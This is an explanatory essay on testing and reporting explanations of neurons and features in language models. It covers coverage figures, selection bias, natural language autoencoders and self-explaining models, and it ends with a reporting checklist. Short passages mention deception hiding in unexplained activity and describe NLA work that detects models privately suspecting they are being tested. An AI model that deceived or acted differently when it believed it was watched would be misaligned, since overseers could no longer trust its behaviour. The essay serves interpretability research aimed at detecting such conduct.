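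The evidence doesn't support the claim that the neuron contributes to legal language, because removing the controls had the same effect. It also doesn't support the claim that the neuron has no effect on the output, since the researcher measured only legal terms and didn't look for backups. The description "decisions by courts and referees" would cover 87 per cent of the sampled firings, but the researcher thought of it after reading them. It needs to be tested on new sentences, including some about decisions by planning committees and exam boards, which might show that the neuron responds to official decisions of every kind.

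### How much an explanation must cover

The figure of 71 per cent depends on counting every firing equally. Suppose that the firings on court decisions all have an activation of 5 and the others 2.5. Court decisions then account for

(0.71 × 5) / (0.71 × 5 + 0.29 × 2.5) ≈ 83 per cent

of the total activation above the threshold, and about 91 per cent if the researcher squares the activations first. All three figures are correct, so a report should say which one it gives.

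How high the figure must be depends on the use. Someone who uses this neuron to find news about courts can tolerate three false alarms in ten results if a person reads them. Someone who deletes it to change how a model writes about courts will also change how the model writes about football, so they need to know about the weak firings too.

The unexplained firings deserve their own description, including what share of the total they make up, how strong they are and what a random sample looks like. Calling them noise is also a claim, which researchers can test by setting only those firings to zero. If this worsens the model's predictions more than matched controls do, the unexplained firings have a function that the description omits. The podcast host Robert Wiblin raised the same worry about whole models in a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google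 DeepMind. If researchers understood 90 per cent of what goes on in a model, Wiblin said, any deception might be in the other 10.

### Choosing neurons from thousands

Suppose a researcher scores descriptions of 10,000 neurons on 20 yes-or-no items each and presents those with at least 17 right answers. A worthless description, no better than a coin flip, scores 17 or more with probability 1,351/1,048,576, or about 0.13 per cent. A good description that is right 90 per cent of the time does so about 87 per cent of the time. If 100 of the descriptions are good and the rest are worthless, the researcher will present about 87 good ones and 13 worthless ones. If only ten are good, the researcher will present about nine good ones and 13 worthless ones, so most of them will be worthless even though all scored at least 17.

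Testing the chosen neurons again on 20 new items removes nearly all the worthless descriptions, but it doesn't make the remaining neurons typical. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts 5,203 GPT-2 neurons as more than half explained, which is 1.7 per cent of the total. An article could describe ten of them accurately and still give readers a false impression of the other 98.3 per cent. To prevent this, a researcher can report the number of neurons searched and the selection rule, then show the results for a random sample, including failures.

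### Positions on the standard

Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah argued for understanding small parts completely, as in the hand-written curve circuit, because neural networks are easy to misunderstand and any dispute about a small enough part can be reduced to arithmetic and logic. He hopes such parts can be a foundation to which other claims in interpretability can be reduced, like axioms in mathematics. He judges a statement by whether it is true in a falsifiable sense, rather than by whether it scores well on a metric or users find it helpful.

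Olah is also more confident in a finding when it leads to a concrete prediction about behaviour. Some neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, respond both to a thing and to its written name. This suggests that a written label could mislead the model, and CLIP did classify an apple as an iPod when a note saying "iPod" was stuck to it. Olah concedes that starting with small parts means a long struggle to reach anything the size of a modern language model.

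In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", and that no field of safety should expect to provide certainty. On this view, interpretability would be one of several imperfect safeguards. If an auditor uses a description of a neuron to decide which conversations to read, the description can be wrong fairly often and still save time.

Nanda still thinks loose wording can do harm. One example is ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. After an edit, the model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave train directions to match. The edit might have replaced the old fact, or it might have added a new one so strong that it overrode the old. Later work supported the second explanation. When a prompt mentions loving the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, an edited model may output "Rome". The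 difference is crucial for anyone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge before publishing a model, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover than deleted knowledge.

Lewis Smith, also at Google DeepMind, doubts that networks divide into nameable features in the first place. Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts that many directions in a network represent simple properties of the input. The essay's target is the stronger assumption that a long enough list of such features would describe the whole computation. Smith gives several reasons for doubt:

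- A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a simple role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so nobody could identify it from the inputs that activate it.
- The meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and this may vary. Smith examined features in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. Their top-activating examples across the whole dataset suggested narrower roles.
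- Some knowledge may not be stored anywhere as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, and no single component then contains the reason.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title. None of this counts against a description that has passed its tests, but it does mean that a low score may have a cause other than a poor explainer, since some neurons may have no X to put in the table. It is also a reason to study what a neuron contributes to a particular task, even when its top examples seem unrelated.

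Šekrst and Geld use intervention as the benchmark because it provides a test that is independent of the explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, the model could have given an answer that refuted them. Šekrst and Geld admit that such tests take a great deal of work for each prompt. They rate an explanation's faithfulness in proportion to how many of its predictions are correct, and they want more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

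That last condition is the most practical guide for studying a single neuron, because it allows a rough description for exploration but requires more for a safety audit. A claim about what a neuron "fires on" doesn't require intervening on the neuron, because the claim isn't about the output. Only a "computes by" claim requires full knowledge of the weights.

### When explanations arrive faster than tests

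Automatic methods have made descriptions cheap to produce. Transluce wrote more than 900,000 for one small language model, at less than five cents per neuron. Checking them all would cost about $2 million at the $2.16 per description that Oikarinen and colleagues paid human raters for image neurons, and it would test only whether the descriptions match when the neurons fire.

One solution is to test a random sample of the descriptions. If 60 of 200 fail, an untested one from the same source has about a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, give or take six points. Readers then know how far to trust the collection, but each description outside the sample is still a hypothesis, and anyone who relies on one needs to test it first.

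### Natural language autoencoders

With neurons there is at least a fixed list to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method that writes a new text for every token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the whole list of activations h in one layer at one token, instead of a single neuron or feature. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

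1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for an explanation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and h takes the place of its embedding. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor reads only these paragraphs and produces its own list of activations, ĥ.

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

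FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each token, and later penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. They report that NLAs often make false claims about the text the model has just read, and that the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat during training.

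Šekrst and Geld object that a text can score well by identifying an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine an explanation that the state fires on apologetic words such as "sorry" and reflects the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry". If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed ĥ. An intervention could distinguish these versions because they predict different behaviour.

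An experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B supports the objection. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes NLAs whose initial training used deliberately false statements about the text. After full training, such an NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries. A language model judged 0.7 per cent of the claims from the NLA trained on false statements plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the ordinary NLA. The false statements usually still quoted the last word correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which was about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. So a correct last word and a rough theme may identify an activation fairly well.

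In another run, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training removed the sentence within 100 steps. It was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help identify any of them. False statements that varied with the text survived. But these NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's best. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about details.

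Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on the score alone. In their best-known check, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference Δ between the two results to the model's activations at the line break:

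h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

Because the edited text contained "mouse", the push might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than a random push did. The edit contained no numbers, so it can't have promoted particular answers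 directly. But the model's behaviour here was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept both results but deny that they support the reconstruction score. "Mouse" leads the reconstructor to produce a different activation, and the experiment shows that this activation affects the rhyme. The model's output under steering confirmed the claim, but a misleading word that led to the same activation would have scored equally well. They also offer a weaker reading of the reward experiment, in which the push acts much like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. On that reading, the activation affects the choice but need not be the model's belief about its reward.

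The disagreement matters most where nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. These signs were more common in safety and ability tests than in ordinary use. They became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and steering the model towards or away from suspicion changed them in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that represents "this prompt looks artificial" would have produced the same results. The results therefore give better support to the claim that the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use than to the claim that the model believes it is being tested.

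Šekrst and Geld propose printing the part of an explanation that identifies an activation separately from the part that says what the activation does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They suggest reusing the rhyme experiment as a routine check, in which a researcher edits one clause and rebuilds the activation. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score doesn't support that clause. If it does change, the researcher can use the difference to steer the model and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

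### Models that explain their own features

Researchers can train a model on existing explanations instead of rewarding reconstruction. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted the direction of an SAE feature into a language model in place of a token and trained the model to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. They then tested it on 1,550 features it hadn't seen. The table gives results for features of Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rated each description's similarity to the Neuronpedia label from 0 to 1.

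| Source of the description | Similarity to the label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| The Neuronpedia label itself | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The trained model learned to do more than copy the nearest label, and it matched the results of that method with only 0.8 per cent of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own workings, because Llama explained its own features better than Qwen explained them. But closely related Llama models explained these features about as well as the original did, so the advantage may come from having similar activations.

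The labels are weak ground truth because they are automatic descriptions of when a feature fires, so a model that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces their errors. The trained model's slightly higher simulation score suggests that it sometimes improves on them, but the scorer was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so the two may share the same patterns of wording. At best, these descriptions support a claim about what a feature "fires on".

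Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of experiments, such as whether replacing an activation with one from another input changes the answer, and to what. This is a better target because anyone can run the experiment and check the prediction.

### What a report on a neuron should state

Another researcher can try to refute a description only if the report contains enough detail to repeat the tests and to design harder ones. It should give:

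- The exact version of the model, the layer and number of the neuron, and whether the claim concerns positive or negative activations.
- The claim in one sentence, with the range of inputs, the threshold for firing and one of the five verbs.
- How the researcher chose this neuron, from how many, and how many wordings came before the final one.
- The test inputs and the activation on each, including the failures, and which inputs the researcher had seen before fixing the claim.
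- For an automatic score, the name of the scorer, the wording of its prompt, and the scores for a shuffled description and for the best rule that ignores the description.
- The share of the neuron's activity that the description covers, how the researcher counted it, and a random sample of the rest.
- For an intervention, the replacement or steering value, the neuron's normal range, the control neurons, and the outputs that should and shouldn't have changed.
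- The rival descriptions that the tests ruled out and those that they didn't.
- The result that would make the researcher withdraw the claim.

The last entry for the court neuron might read: "I will withdraw the claim 'fires on nouns for a court's decision' if the activation exceeds 2 on fewer than 80 per cent of such nouns in 300 random sentences from any large English news collection." The untested rival explanation, "official decisions", should appear too, with a suggestion to try the neuron on planning committee minutes.
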